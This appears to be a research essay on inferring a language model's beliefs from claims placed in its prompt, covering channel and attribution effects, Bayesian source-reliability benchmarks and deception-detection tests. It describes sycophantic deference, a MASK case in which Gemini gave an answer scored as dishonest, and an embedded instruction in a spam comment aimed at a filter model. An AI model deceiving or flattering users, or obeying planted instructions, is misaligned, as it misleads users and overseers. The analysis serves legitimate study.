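# Source and speaker effects when inferring a language model's beliefs from claims placed in its prompt

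## How a fact placed in a prompt is used to infer belief

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. Companies train some of these models further to reply as conversational assistants or carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers often want to know what such a model believes, such as whether it believes that a patient is ill, that it is being tested, or that an answer it has just given is false. Beliefs matter most in the study of deception, because a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker does not believe it. Asking the model directly helps little when its honesty is in doubt. Researchers therefore commonly place a factual claim, called a *prompted assertion*, in the model's input and observe whether its behaviour changes.

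A change in a model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of a change in its beliefs. For example, an AI agent might book freight by ferry if the ferry is running that day and by road if not. A tester adds the words "the ferry is cancelled" to its prompt, and the agent books a lorry. The agent may now believe that there is no ferry, but it may also be humouring the user who said so, following what it took to be an instruction, or treating the task as an exercise about an imaginary ferry.

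### The parts of a chat model's input

A chat model reads one long text, which the software around it divides into messages, each with a role. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system (messages from OpenAI), developer (from whoever builds an application on the model), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (the output of programs such as a web search). The application, not the model, assigns the roles. Researchers mostly use "system prompt" to mean the standing text at the start of a conversation, whoever wrote it, and here the term covers both system and developer messages.

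A retrieved document, such as a web page or company file, has no role of its own and may appear as tool output or in a user message. Developers can also insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, although OpenAI's developer reference pages describe messages in that role as presumably the model's own earlier output. A tester can therefore make it appear that the freight agent itself reported the cancellation ten minutes ago.

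A claim's *channel* is the part of the input that carries it. Its *attribution* is what the text says about who made the claim. The two vary independently. For example, a user message can quote the harbour master, and a tool output can contain a stranger's forum post.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. It says that its released models do not yet follow the document fully. Tool outputs, files and quoted text have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instruction inside them as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a spam filter receives a comment that tells language models the comment is not spam. The filter should still mark it as spam.

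OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this ranking, known as an *instruction hierarchy*, as a way to resolve conflicts between instructions from different sources. The hierarchy does not rank sources by how reliable their factual claims are. If the port's website says "book by road", the agent should not obey it. But if the same page lists today's ferry as cancelled, the agent has good reason to take that into account. The port may know far more about today's sailings than the developer does, even though the developer's instructions take priority.

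Apart from its input, a model has *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it can answer from training alone. The freight agent, for example, may know from training that this ferry usually runs on Tuesdays. This knowledge is stored in the model's numerical weights. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that adding information to the input does not change the weights, so it does not affect the model's answers to other inputs. If a claim in the prompt produces a belief at all, that belief is limited to the one conversation.

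A model's answers also vary between conversations that contain the same information. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. For a given case, typically about half of the variation in the answers depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. A single booking that switches from ferry to road is therefore weak evidence that the claim caused the switch. The tester needs many runs with the claim and many without it to estimate *uptake*, the rate at which a model gives the answer the claim supports when it would otherwise have given another.

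### The behavioural definition of belief

The definition behind this method comes from causal games, which are diagrams of a decision problem. They show the chance events, the agents' choices and payoffs, what influences what, and what each agent can see before it chooses. Francis Ward and colleagues used them in 2023 to define belief without reference to anything inside the agent. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definition. An agent believes a proposition φ if

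1. it acts as though it observes that φ is true, and
2. it would act differently if it observed that φ is false.

If the agent would do the same in both cases, its belief about φ cannot be identified from its behaviour. Starace and colleagues prefer to call what the definition captures "acceptance", and they consider it testable by changing the inputs and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Let A be what the agent actually does, A(φ) what it would do if it observed φ, and A(¬φ) what it would do if it observed the opposite. The agent believes φ when A = A(φ) and A(φ) ≠ A(¬φ). For example, let φ be "the ferry runs today". The freight agent would send a load by ferry if it observed φ and by road if it observed ¬φ, so if it books the ferry, it believes that the ferry runs. If a contract commits every load to lorries, the agent would use the road in both cases, and we can't infer from its bookings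 what it believes about the ferry.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give an example of a false belief. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. An attacker, who cannot see which, wants to attack only a weak defender. In equilibrium, the defender stands its ground whether it is strong or weak, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. Suppose the defender is weak. The attacker holds off, just as it would if it had observed that the defender was strong. If it had observed that the defender was weak, it would have attacked. It therefore believes, wrongly, that the defender is strong. The attacker never observes the defender's strength, but Sahbane and colleagues can work out what it would do if it did because they specified its payoffs.

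The definition treats belief as all or nothing, but belief usually comes in degrees. Smolin and Wilder treat it as a number between 0 and 1, and some of their test prompts fix the probability at which a model ought to switch from one action to another. If a bet gains r points when an event happens and loses one point when it does not, a bettor who maximises the expected score should accept whenever the probability of the event exceeds 1/(r + 1). Suppose booking the ferry saves the company four hours if it runs and loses one hour if it does not. Then r is 4, and the agent should book whenever the probability of a sailing exceeds 0.2. A report of a cancellation might cut the agent's confidence in a sailing from 0.95 to 0.4, but the agent would still book the ferry. A tester who looked only at the booking would conclude that the report had made no difference.

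### From observing a fact to being told it

A tester cannot carry out condition 2 as stated with a chat model, because a text-only agent cannot see the harbour. The tester instead states the fact in the prompt. The tester then learns what the agent does when it observes that someone, in some role, has said there is no ferry, rather than A(¬φ), what the agent does when it observes that there is no ferry.

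Starace and colleagues note that an agent in a causal game never holds a false belief about a proposition it observes directly. A sentence in a prompt, however, can be out of date, careless, a joke or a trick, and a sensible listener will give it only as much weight as the speaker's reliability warrants. Replacing the observation with a sentence is therefore harmless only when the agent treats the speaker's word as conclusive.

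The agent can also see the intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) distinguishes interventions that an agent knows about before it chooses its policy from interventions that stay hidden from it. Only a visible intervention lets the agent adapt its policy. The parallel with prompting is loose, since training has already fixed the model's weights before anyone writes the prompt. But the inserted sentence both states something about the ferry and gives the model a clue about what kind of task it is in.

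Psychologists who experiment on language models have run into the same difficulty. An experimenter can keep human subjects from knowing which condition they are in, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that a language model reconstructs the whole scenario from the manipulation, as if asked to describe a plausible situation, and that this mixes the effect of the treatment with background assumptions. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) similarly argues that changing one detail in a prompt can shift others that the experimenter left unstated and meant to hold constant. For example, a cancelled ferry suggests a storm, which may also close the coast road. An agent that responds by postponing the shipment may therefore still believe the report.

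The known remedies are poorly suited to belief tests. The tester can specify the weather and the state of the road, but Gui and Toubia found that added detail leads a model to overweight whatever the prompt mentions. They prefer telling the model about the experimental design, which does seem to help when simulating consumers. But this defeats the purpose of a belief test, because an agent told that a tester chose the ferry's status for an experiment has good reason not to believe what it reads about the ferry.

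### A distrusted speaker and an authoritative channel

The difference between observing a fact and being told it can produce errors in both directions. Suppose the agent has checked the timetable and believes that the ferry is running. A road haulier looking for business tells it in a user message that the ferry is cancelled, but the agent books the ferry anyway. The tester reruns the conversation with the haulier saying that the ferry is running, and the agent books it again. Because the agent acts the same way in both cases, the test, read literally, cannot identify its belief. Yet if the agent had seen a camera feed showing an empty berth, it would have sent the load by road. The agent did have a belief about the ferry, and the test shows only that it does not trust the haulier.

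When the sentence is in the system prompt, the agent may act on it without believing it. The agent books a lorry if the prompt says "the ferry is cancelled today" and the ferry if it says "the ferry is running today", so both conditions for belief appear to hold. But if the agent has also looked up the port's live departures, which show the ferry leaving on time, it may still believe the ferry is running and book the lorry out of obedience. It may assume that the company has its reasons, such as a quarrel with the ferry operator. Models have some encouragement to read a system prompt this way, because OpenAI asks them to look past the literal wording of instructions to the intent behind them.

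*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a model can mistake background text for an instruction to play a part. In one example, from an honesty test called MASK, the model is given the role of an agent guarding secret documents under the White House. The system prompt says there has been an incident, and the President then asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and wrote the reply as a scene from a thriller. Under the test's rules this answer is dishonest, because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, doubt that Gemini believed the facility existed. When they asked it what job the writer of such a prompt most likely had, it very often answered AI researcher or engineer, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

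### Four readings of a changed answer

Suppose the agent did switch to the lorry after reading about the cancellation. It might have done so for any of four reasons. *Updating* means it counted the claim as evidence about the ferry. *Deference to the user*, often called sycophancy, means it went along with the claim because the user holds that opinion, giving that opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. *Compliance* means it treated the claim as an instruction or a rule of the task. *Conditional answering* means it answered on the prompt's terms, as a pupil answers "according to the passage", without taking the claim to be true of any actual ferry.

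A single booking cannot separate these readings. They do predict different results when the tester changes something else.

| Reading | New speaker | New channel | New audience | Later question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | The harbour master moves the agent more than a passer-by does | Matters only as a clue to reliability | Booking unchanged | The agent also expects a quiet harbour café; fresh evidence can reverse the switch |
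| Deference to the user | Effect shrinks if an equally well-informed third party makes the claim | Strongest in the user message | Effect shrinks if the user will not see the answer | The old answer returns once the user drops the opinion |
| Compliance | The agent's manager moves it more than the harbour master does | Strongest in the system prompt, weak in tool output | Same for everyone the instruction covers | The old answer returns once the manager lifts the instruction |
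| Conditional answering | Little effect; an invented speaker does as well | Little effect while the question refers to the text | Same for anyone who asks on those terms | The old answer returns when someone asks about the real ferry |

Actual results will rarely fit one row. A developer may be both the agent's superior and a good source on the company's own shipments, in which case updating and compliance both predict a strong effect from the system prompt. A user may also have first-hand knowledge, for example from standing on the quay. To isolate deference, the tester must find a third party who knows as much as the user and ensure that the model treats the two as equally informed. The readings can also all be true, with each explaining part of the uptake.

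Changes of audience need particular care because a model may say different things to different listeners without changing its belief. For example, OpenAI's preferred answer to whether the tooth fairy is real avoids a plain no because a parent may be reading it with a child, but nobody would infer that the model is undecided. An action such as a booking is therefore better evidence of belief than a remark. An agent with tools can provide such evidence, but as Smith and colleagues point out, a language model in pure conversation has no actions to compare with its words.

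Some of the more telling results have come from follow-up questions. Smith and colleagues followed the MASK prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini almost always dropped the character and named itself correctly, as conditional answering predicts. But when given a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, Gemini hardly ever gave up the new identity under ordinary questioning. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the flat statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, and reject the alternative that Gemini was only following its system prompt.

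Their argument is good but doesn't rule out another explanation. A request to drop the act cancels an order to pretend but not the statement "You are Qwen", so a merely obedient model might show the same contrast. The MASK prompts count against this explanation, since they also state the model's identity outright and Gemini readily dropped it. The two sets of prompts differ in plausibility, and all four models that Smith and colleagues asked judged the Qwen prompts far more believable than the MASK ones.

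Persona prompts about historical figures are a clearer example of conditional answering. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used system prompts to have Meta's Llama 3.3 70B speak as people such as Darwin. The model took on the identity in every check, but the paper's measure of what the model internally represents as true hardly changed.

### The behaviourist's objection

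A behaviourist may find much of this discussion pointless. Smith and colleagues adopt a widely held view on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this approach with the example of a raccoon. He argued that we can call the raccoon's inner state a "registration" instead of a belief, but the reasoning from that state to the animal's behaviour stays the same. On this view, if the freight agent books lorries, warns customers of delays and cancels the dockside pickup, it believes that the ferry is off, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" believes this or is only complying perfectly.

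This position has gained support as models have improved. In 2021 Hase and colleagues tested small models for signs of belief, including whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded and whether it accepts what follows from its own answers. Consistency under rewording was below 70 percent, and they concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Smolin and Wilder tested newer models on 500 cases from each of three fields (screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments), with 16 differently worded questions and decisions per case. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some prompts and used it to predict its answers to others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. But Smolin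 and Wilder varied the question and not the source of the information, so their result shows that capable models act on something like a belief, but not which of the four readings applies when a model's answer follows a stranger's claim.

Behaviour can also reveal a belief only to a limited level of detail. Someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. Smith and colleagues use this case to argue that, beyond a certain level of detail, there may be no fact about what the person believes, such as whether the keycard is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. The problem is worse with language models because behaviour depends on both beliefs and goals. An observer can guess a hungry animal's goal and work back to its belief, but for a chat model both are uncertain. The lorry booking fits an agent that wants to deliver on time and believes that there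 is no ferry as well as it fits one that wants to follow instructions and believes that there is a ferry.

The behaviourist can accept all of this and still use the four readings, because they predict different behaviour. An agent that has updated will advise a foot passenger not to go to the harbour, while an agent that is complying with a rule about freight may send the passenger to the ferry. Applying the definition of belief separately to the complying agent's two decisions can give opposite verdicts, because the agent makes the booking as though the ferry is not running but advises the passenger as though it is. Such cases are why it is useful to test how far a new answer carries over to other tasks.

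Distinguishing between two readings has no practical use if they agree about every situation the agent will ever meet. If the company uses the agent only for freight, under one system prompt that nobody edits, the difference between obedience and belief doesn't matter to the company. It usually matters to researchers, because they want to apply their conclusions to settings they have not tested. A model in the middle of a role-play would step out of it if somebody asked, but Smith and colleagues consider it ambiguous whether that is enough to say that the model does not believe the story while nobody asks.

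## How far a source's word should move an answer

If the freight agent is updating its beliefs, the harbour master's word should move them further than a passer-by's. Once we know how reliable each speaker is, we can calculate how much further with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. We can then judge whether a model's response to a speaker is reasonable by comparing it with the result.

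### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose a question has n possible answers and a source names one of them. The source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the n − 1 wrong answers. If the named answer is true, the source had probability r of naming it. If some other answer is true, the source had probability (1 − r)/(n − 1) of landing on this particular error. The ratio of the two is

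r(n − 1)/(1 − r).

A Bayesian listener multiplies the odds of the named answer against every other answer by this factor. The odds among the other answers don't change.

For example, suppose the agent has to say which of four piers the ferry leaves from. From training alone, it gives pier 1 a probability of 0.90, pier 3 a probability of 0.05, and the other two 0.025 each, so the odds favour pier 1 over pier 3 by 18 to 1. A dock worker who is right 80 percent of the time says the ferry leaves from pier 3. The factor is 0.80 × 3/0.20 = 12, which reduces the odds to 1.5 to 1, so the agent should still answer pier 1. If the harbour master, who is right 95 percent of the time, says the same thing instead, the factor is 57. The odds then favour pier 3 by about 3.2 to 1, and the agent should change its answer. The agent should switch to pier 3 when the source's reliability is above about 0.86.

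If the agent follows the harbour master and not the dock worker, that therefore doesn't prove it is biased towards people with titles, because treating the two alike would be a mistake given their reliabilities. The agent may still have taken account of the dock worker's report, which should have cut its confidence in pier 1 from 0.90 to 0.58.

Log-odds are often easier to work with, because the source's word adds a fixed amount to the listener's log-odds, whatever the listener thought before. The amount is zero when r = 1/n. For example, someone who guesses at random among four piers is right a quarter of the time, so their guess should not change the listener's log-odds. If a source is right less often than chance, its word should count against the answer it names.

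With only two options, the rule is simpler. The listener should switch only if the source's reliability r exceeds the listener's own confidence p (Yang and Yeung, 2026, *Resist, Update, Reject*). A source that is right 75 percent of the time should overturn an answer held with 0.70 confidence but not one held with 0.80, so no fixed level of trust in a source gives the right decision in both cases.

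### Models that know the stated reliability

Tests of this benchmark state the source's reliability in the prompt. Yang and Yeung gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, clues that determined how confident it should be. A source then asserted the opposite answer and stated its own reliability. Before any extra training, the model made the right decision 64 percent of the time. When a prestigious source with a stated accuracy no better than chance contradicted it, the model kept its answer only 44 percent of the time.

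Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, sampled each model's answers to four-option exam questions hundreds of times with and without a hint, and varied the stated accuracy of the hint's source from 0 to 100 percent. If a model took the stated accuracy at face value and followed Bayes' rule, its shift towards the hinted answer would grow by 5.89 units of log-odds between 5 and 95 percent accuracy, which multiplies the odds by 361. The measured shift grew by 1.46 units in a small Qwen model, a factor of about 4.3, and by 0.40 units in a small Gemma model, a factor of about 1.5. Both models also moved towards the hinted answer when the source's stated accuracy was 25 percent, the same as chance, and even when it was zero.

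One defence of the models is that they may not fully believe the stated figure. A listener who half believes the label "25 percent accurate", and who assumes that people offering an answer usually know something, would also respond weakly to the number and lean towards the answer. I expect this explains some of the result, but it fits the zero-accuracy case badly. The models also had no general difficulty with negative evidence. Guo and colleagues found that both models moved away from an option when the hint was that a professor thought it was *not* the answer.

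Larger models may do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. However, it measures the correlation between expected and observed updates, so a model that always moved a third as far as it should could still score well. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

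### The evidence-integration law

The benchmark assumes that the listener gives its original opinion full weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, drop that assumption. Their *evidence-integration law* is

final log-odds = w × original log-odds + evidence term.

Here w is the *prior weight*, the share of the model's original preference between two answers that remains after it reads a claim. (Kawada and Kellis write it as 1 + a.) An ideal Bayesian has w = 1 and, for a source that errs uniformly, an evidence term equal to the logarithm of the factor above. In a real model, the evidence term can also reflect the claim's wording, the role of the message containing it, the model's competence at the problem and any check the model makes of the answer. Models often fail to use their own checks, however.

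A low prior weight is enough to make the agent wrongly change its answer after the dock worker's report. The original log-odds of pier 3 against pier 1 are log(1/18), or −2.89. With w = 0.4, they shrink to −1.16. The dock worker's report adds log 12, or 2.48, which brings the log-odds to 1.33, or odds of about 3.8 to 1 for pier 3.

| Source's reliability | Factor | Pier 3 against pier 1, w = 1 | Pier 3 against pier 1, w = 0.4 |
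|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 to 18 | 1 to 3.2 |
| 0.60 | 4.5 | 1 to 4 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 1 to 1.5 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 57 | 3.2 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

In the last column, the agent weighs every source correctly but gives its own opinion too little weight, so it defers to any source whose reliability exceeds about 0.51. A tester who saw only the changed answer might well conclude that the agent trusts dock workers too much. To tell the two faults apart, the tester has to keep the speaker fixed and vary how strongly the model favoured its original answer.

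Kawada and Kellis did this mainly with arithmetic. For a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15, they showed a model a series of wrong results and recorded the probability it gave to each one and to the correct answer, with and without the claim. The slope of the final log-odds against the original log-odds is w. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, and between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 further combinations of model and subject. It was lower when the claim appeared in a tool's output than when it came from the user.

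A weight below 1 can be reasonable. The benchmark assumes the model's 0.90 is accurate, but a model that is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 0.90 should discount its own opinion. The models in these experiments had to answer immediately, without showing any working, so their answers may deserve a discount. But this would not explain why the discount depends on the channel, since being contradicted by a calculator doesn't make a model's first guess any less reliable.

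Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, so the models kept nearly all of their original preference and a hint added a roughly constant amount on top. This may be because their models reasoned at length before answering, but the models were also smaller and answered multiple-choice questions instead of producing numbers, so we can't tell which difference matters. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can depart from the benchmark in either term of the law, by discounting its own opinion or by giving a source's word an influence that the source's reliability does not justify.

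The law also treats the claim as affecting only the answer it names, which is an approximation. In arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis found that the shown value received between 31 and 60 percent of the total push, and the rest went to the correct answer and other nearby values. In the multiple-choice experiments, the options the hint did not name kept roughly their original proportions.

When two people speak in turn, a low prior weight also makes their order matter, whereas the order of two independent reports makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian. Under the law, each new message discounts everything that came before it, including the previous message. With w = 0.4, the original opinion has 0.16 of its initial strength after two messages. Kawada and Kellis found, as predicted, that later messages weigh more and that a second message in agreement adds less than the first. An experimenter who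 puts a true statement and a false one in the same prompt should therefore try both orders.

### Errors the model already finds plausible

A model needs less evidence to switch to a wrong answer if it already found that answer plausible. Suppose the agent is less sure and gives pier 1 a probability of 0.60 and pier 3 a probability of 0.30. The dock worker's factor of 12 turns odds of 2 to 1 against pier 3 into 6 to 1 in favour. If pier 3 had started at 0.01, the same report would have left the odds at 5 to 1 against it. Both results can be rational, because the report has the same strength in each case.

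Kawada and Kellis measured this effect by finding each model's most frequent wrong answer to a problem and comparing it with other wrong values of similar size. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most frequent wrong answer 65 percent of the time and the matched alternatives 6 percent of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted theirs 99 percent of the time and the alternatives 63 to 66 percent of the time. The gap was larger than the measured probabilities alone could explain in the models where such an excess could be detected.

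An ideal listener would also consider which mistakes the source tends to make, so two sources with the same overall accuracy can warrant different responses to the same claim. The factor of 12 relied on the dock worker's errors being spread evenly over the wrong piers. Suppose instead that the dock worker says "pier 3" in nine out of ten mistakes, perhaps because the ferry used to leave from there. The factor is then 0.80/(0.20 × 0.9), or about 4.4, because this person usually says "pier 3" when wrong. A language model's most plausible error may likewise be the one that another model, trained on similar text, would make. When the second model repeats the error, the first should treat the agreement as weaker evidence than it appears to be.

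The value of a source also depends on how well the model does without it. On problems a model almost never solved, Kawada and Kellis found that showing it a near miss raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. On problems it usually solved, the same kind of error cut the rate from 76 to 22 percent. A comparison between speakers should therefore use the same claims and questions for each, or differences in the claims' plausibility and the questions' difficulty will look like differences in trust.

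### Who really sent the message

So far the agent has known who is speaking. In practice it reads text, and Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of *provenance*, or origin, that a message can have:

- *Claimed provenance* is what the text asserts about where it came from, such as "the harbour master says". This is what attribution supplies.
- *Role-based provenance* is the message's position in the conversation format, such as a tool message. It corresponds roughly to the channel.
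- *Authenticated provenance* is an origin that something outside the text has established.

A model that sees only a transcript must respond in the same way whoever wrote it. Suppose a harbour master and a prankster could both have produced the same transcript. If the model trusts it more because the harbour master might have written it, the prankster gets that extra trust too. More generally, let D measure how differently the two write, from 0 if their messages follow the same pattern to 1 if they never produce the same text. If each is equally likely to be the author, even the best possible guesser will misidentify the author at least (1 − D)/2 of the time. With D = 0.6, that is one message in five. If the prankster copies the harbour master's style perfectly, D falls to 0 and the guesser will be wrong half the time.

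Authentication solves the problem. The port's computer can attach a code computed from the message and a secret key, and software outside the conversation can check the code. Without the key, the prankster has a negligible chance of forging a valid one.

A message's role is usually harder to fake than a claim, because the application assigns it and an ordinary user can't create a tool message. But the role shows only how the text reached the model. A web search tool, for example, will return a page that a prankster wrote. In an experiment, the tester normally writes the whole transcript, including the supposed tool outputs, so the model can't determine whether a real tool produced them.

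Attribution is still useful evidence, since most people who say they are the harbour master may be telling the truth. If 80 percent of such messages are genuine and the rest come from people guessing among the four piers, the effective reliability is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.81, and the factor falls from 57 to about 13. That is less than 18, so the agent should stay with pier 1. A model that does not follow the harbour master in an experiment may suspect that there is no harbour master. This suspicion is plausible, given how readily Gemini attributed artificial-looking prompts to AI researchers.

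### When nobody states the reliability

The largest gap in the benchmark is the value of r, the source's reliability. People seldom say how often they are right, and a tester who doesn't know what reliability the model should assume can't tell how far the model's answer should have moved.

The best way to estimate reliability is from a track record. Where there is none, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, describe two strategies. A listener can assume that strangers are moderately reliable, say right two times in three, and keep that estimate fixed. Or the listener can judge the source by how plausible its claim is, so that a report changes the listener's opinion of both the claim and the source. According to *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, hearing somebody say that the Earth is flat should lower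 our estimate of that person's reliability.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two Bayesian versions of the second strategy. In the philosopher Erik Olsson's version, the listener considers a range of possible reliabilities, and for a single yes-or-no report their average replaces r. Suppose the agent gives a 5 percent probability to the ferry's being cancelled, and a stranger says that it is. Under the starting assumptions that Hahn and colleagues chose for their simulations, the stranger's average reliability is 0.67. After the report, the agent's probability of a cancellation rises to only 9.5 percent, and its estimate of the stranger's reliability falls to 0.52. If the stranger repeats the claim and the agent treats this as a separate report, the probability rises only to about 10 percent. These small changes follow from Bayes' theorem,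 though a tester might mistake them for stubbornness.

In the other version, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, so it can't represent a consistent liar. Olsson's can, so a sufficiently distrusted speaker lowers the listener's belief in whatever they say. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither version solves the underlying problem that the listener uses uncertain opinions to judge the source and then uses the source to revise those opinions. In the simulations by Hahn and colleagues, judging sources by plausibility was about as accurate as assuming a fixed reliability, but it also drove some groups of agents to opposite extremes.

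Since rational listeners can start from different assumptions, a tester can calculate the reliability that would justify the observed shift. On four-option questions, Guo and colleagues found that "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of the named answer by at least 2 on average in the Qwen and Gemma models. A shift of 2 would be rational if the dog were right about 71 percent of the time. No sensible assumption about dogs supports that level of reliability, so here we can reject rational updating as the full explanation without knowing the exact value of r.

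Well-known sources are an intermediate case, because outsiders have rated their reliability even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure. Published reliability ratings existed for all 132 sites. When two sites were compared, the models moved further toward the more reliable site's figure at a rate close to chance, and a site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability. Ignorance of the ratings could explain part of this, but telling models to rate the source first improved their discernment, so at least some of them seem to have had relevant knowledge they weren't using.

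Even a shift of exactly the right size doesn't settle what a model believes. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, point out that different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model can choose as Bayes' theorem requires without holding the beliefs it prescribes. We also can't infer from the size of a shift how firmly the model holds its new answer. One head in two coin tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should change the estimate far more after two tosses than after forty.

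Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly models held an estimate by showing them further coin tosses and working out how many tosses the original estimate was worth. The result could depend on how the question was worded. After a source had stated the coin's rate of heads, one question produced an estimate that no further tosses could change. Another question, for which Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, produced an estimate that changed as if it rested on 54 earlier tosses.

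## Experiments that change only the named source

The Bayesian benchmark requires a figure for the speaker's reliability, which prompts seldom provide. A tester can still check whether the speaker matters by changing only the named source and keeping the claim and its place in the prompt the same. If the freight agent books a lorry when the harbour master reports the cancellation, but books the ferry when a passer-by reports it in the same words, then the named source affected the agent's choice.

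### Invented facts from invented sources

When an experiment names real sources, what the model has read about them can affect its answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by using fictional facts and fictional sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset, each with a table of attributes, and changed one attribute at a time to an equally plausible value, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, both tables list Sarah Kim as having brown eyes and owning a small business, but one gives her birth date as October 1986 and the other as August 1987. The heading of one table might name the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights as its source, and the other a social media user called @AthleticRecess3286. The model must choose the right date by answering A or B.

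A model may lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the source, such as a habit of choosing the first table. Schuster and colleagues therefore asked each question with and without the sources and took the difference:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources).

P(A) is the probability the model gives to table A's answer, scaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. For example, if a model gives October 1986 a probability of 0.55 when neither table names a source, and 0.80 when the table with that date cites the registry and the other cites the social media user, its preference for the registry is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The published figures are averages over all pairs and both table orders.

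All 13 open-weight models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Rewording the instructions reduced that number to nine but didn't change the combined ranking.

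The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. To test whether the models were just favouring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID. The preference disappeared, which suggests that the models were responding to what the number meant.

We can't tell from these results whether the preferences are the right size. Suppose a listener starts undecided between the two dates and thinks the registry is right 95 percent of the time and the user 70 percent, with independent errors. The odds should then be about 8 to 1 in the registry's favour. If the listener instead thinks the user is right 80 percent of the time, the odds fall below 5 to 1. Nobody can say which figure is right for an invented user. The measured preferences may also be too low, because a model that nearly always picks the first table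 has little room to show any other preference.

### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media users who agreed with each other, and presented the users' answer in three ways:

- When two users each had their own copy of the table, the models' preference shifted by 34 percentage points on average, and all 13 now favoured the users.
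- When a single table named both users in its heading, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.
- When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points, and all 13 models again favoured the user.

Two independent witnesses are better evidence than one, and putting their claims in the same table doesn't change how good that evidence is. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence. The models were therefore responding mostly to the number of copies. Telling them to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as it had without the repetition. Together with a reminder to consider credibility, this training cut the effect by nearly 80 percent.

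People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that familiarity can also raise ratings of liking and importance, and that most studies do not check whether the effect is specific to truth. A second copy of a claim in the prompt may likewise make an answer easier for the model to produce without making the model treat that answer as better supported.

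Some newer models handle repetition much better when the prompt states where each report came from. The scenarios in Zhang, Jiang and Lu's *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) state which original observation each message is based on. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed them by 6. When the second speaker had a separate observation, the choices changed by a further 59 points. Not all language models therefore have the weakness that Schuster and colleagues found, but a tester should still present competing claims equally often.

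### Does forced choice create the preference?

A model that must answer A or B can't say that the tables don't settle Sarah Kim's birthday. It might have no view and pick the registry's date only because it has to choose. Schuster and colleagues tested this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". Every model's preferences between source types remained consistent, and 11 of the 13 gave the same ranking as before, so the ranking is not an artefact of having only two options.

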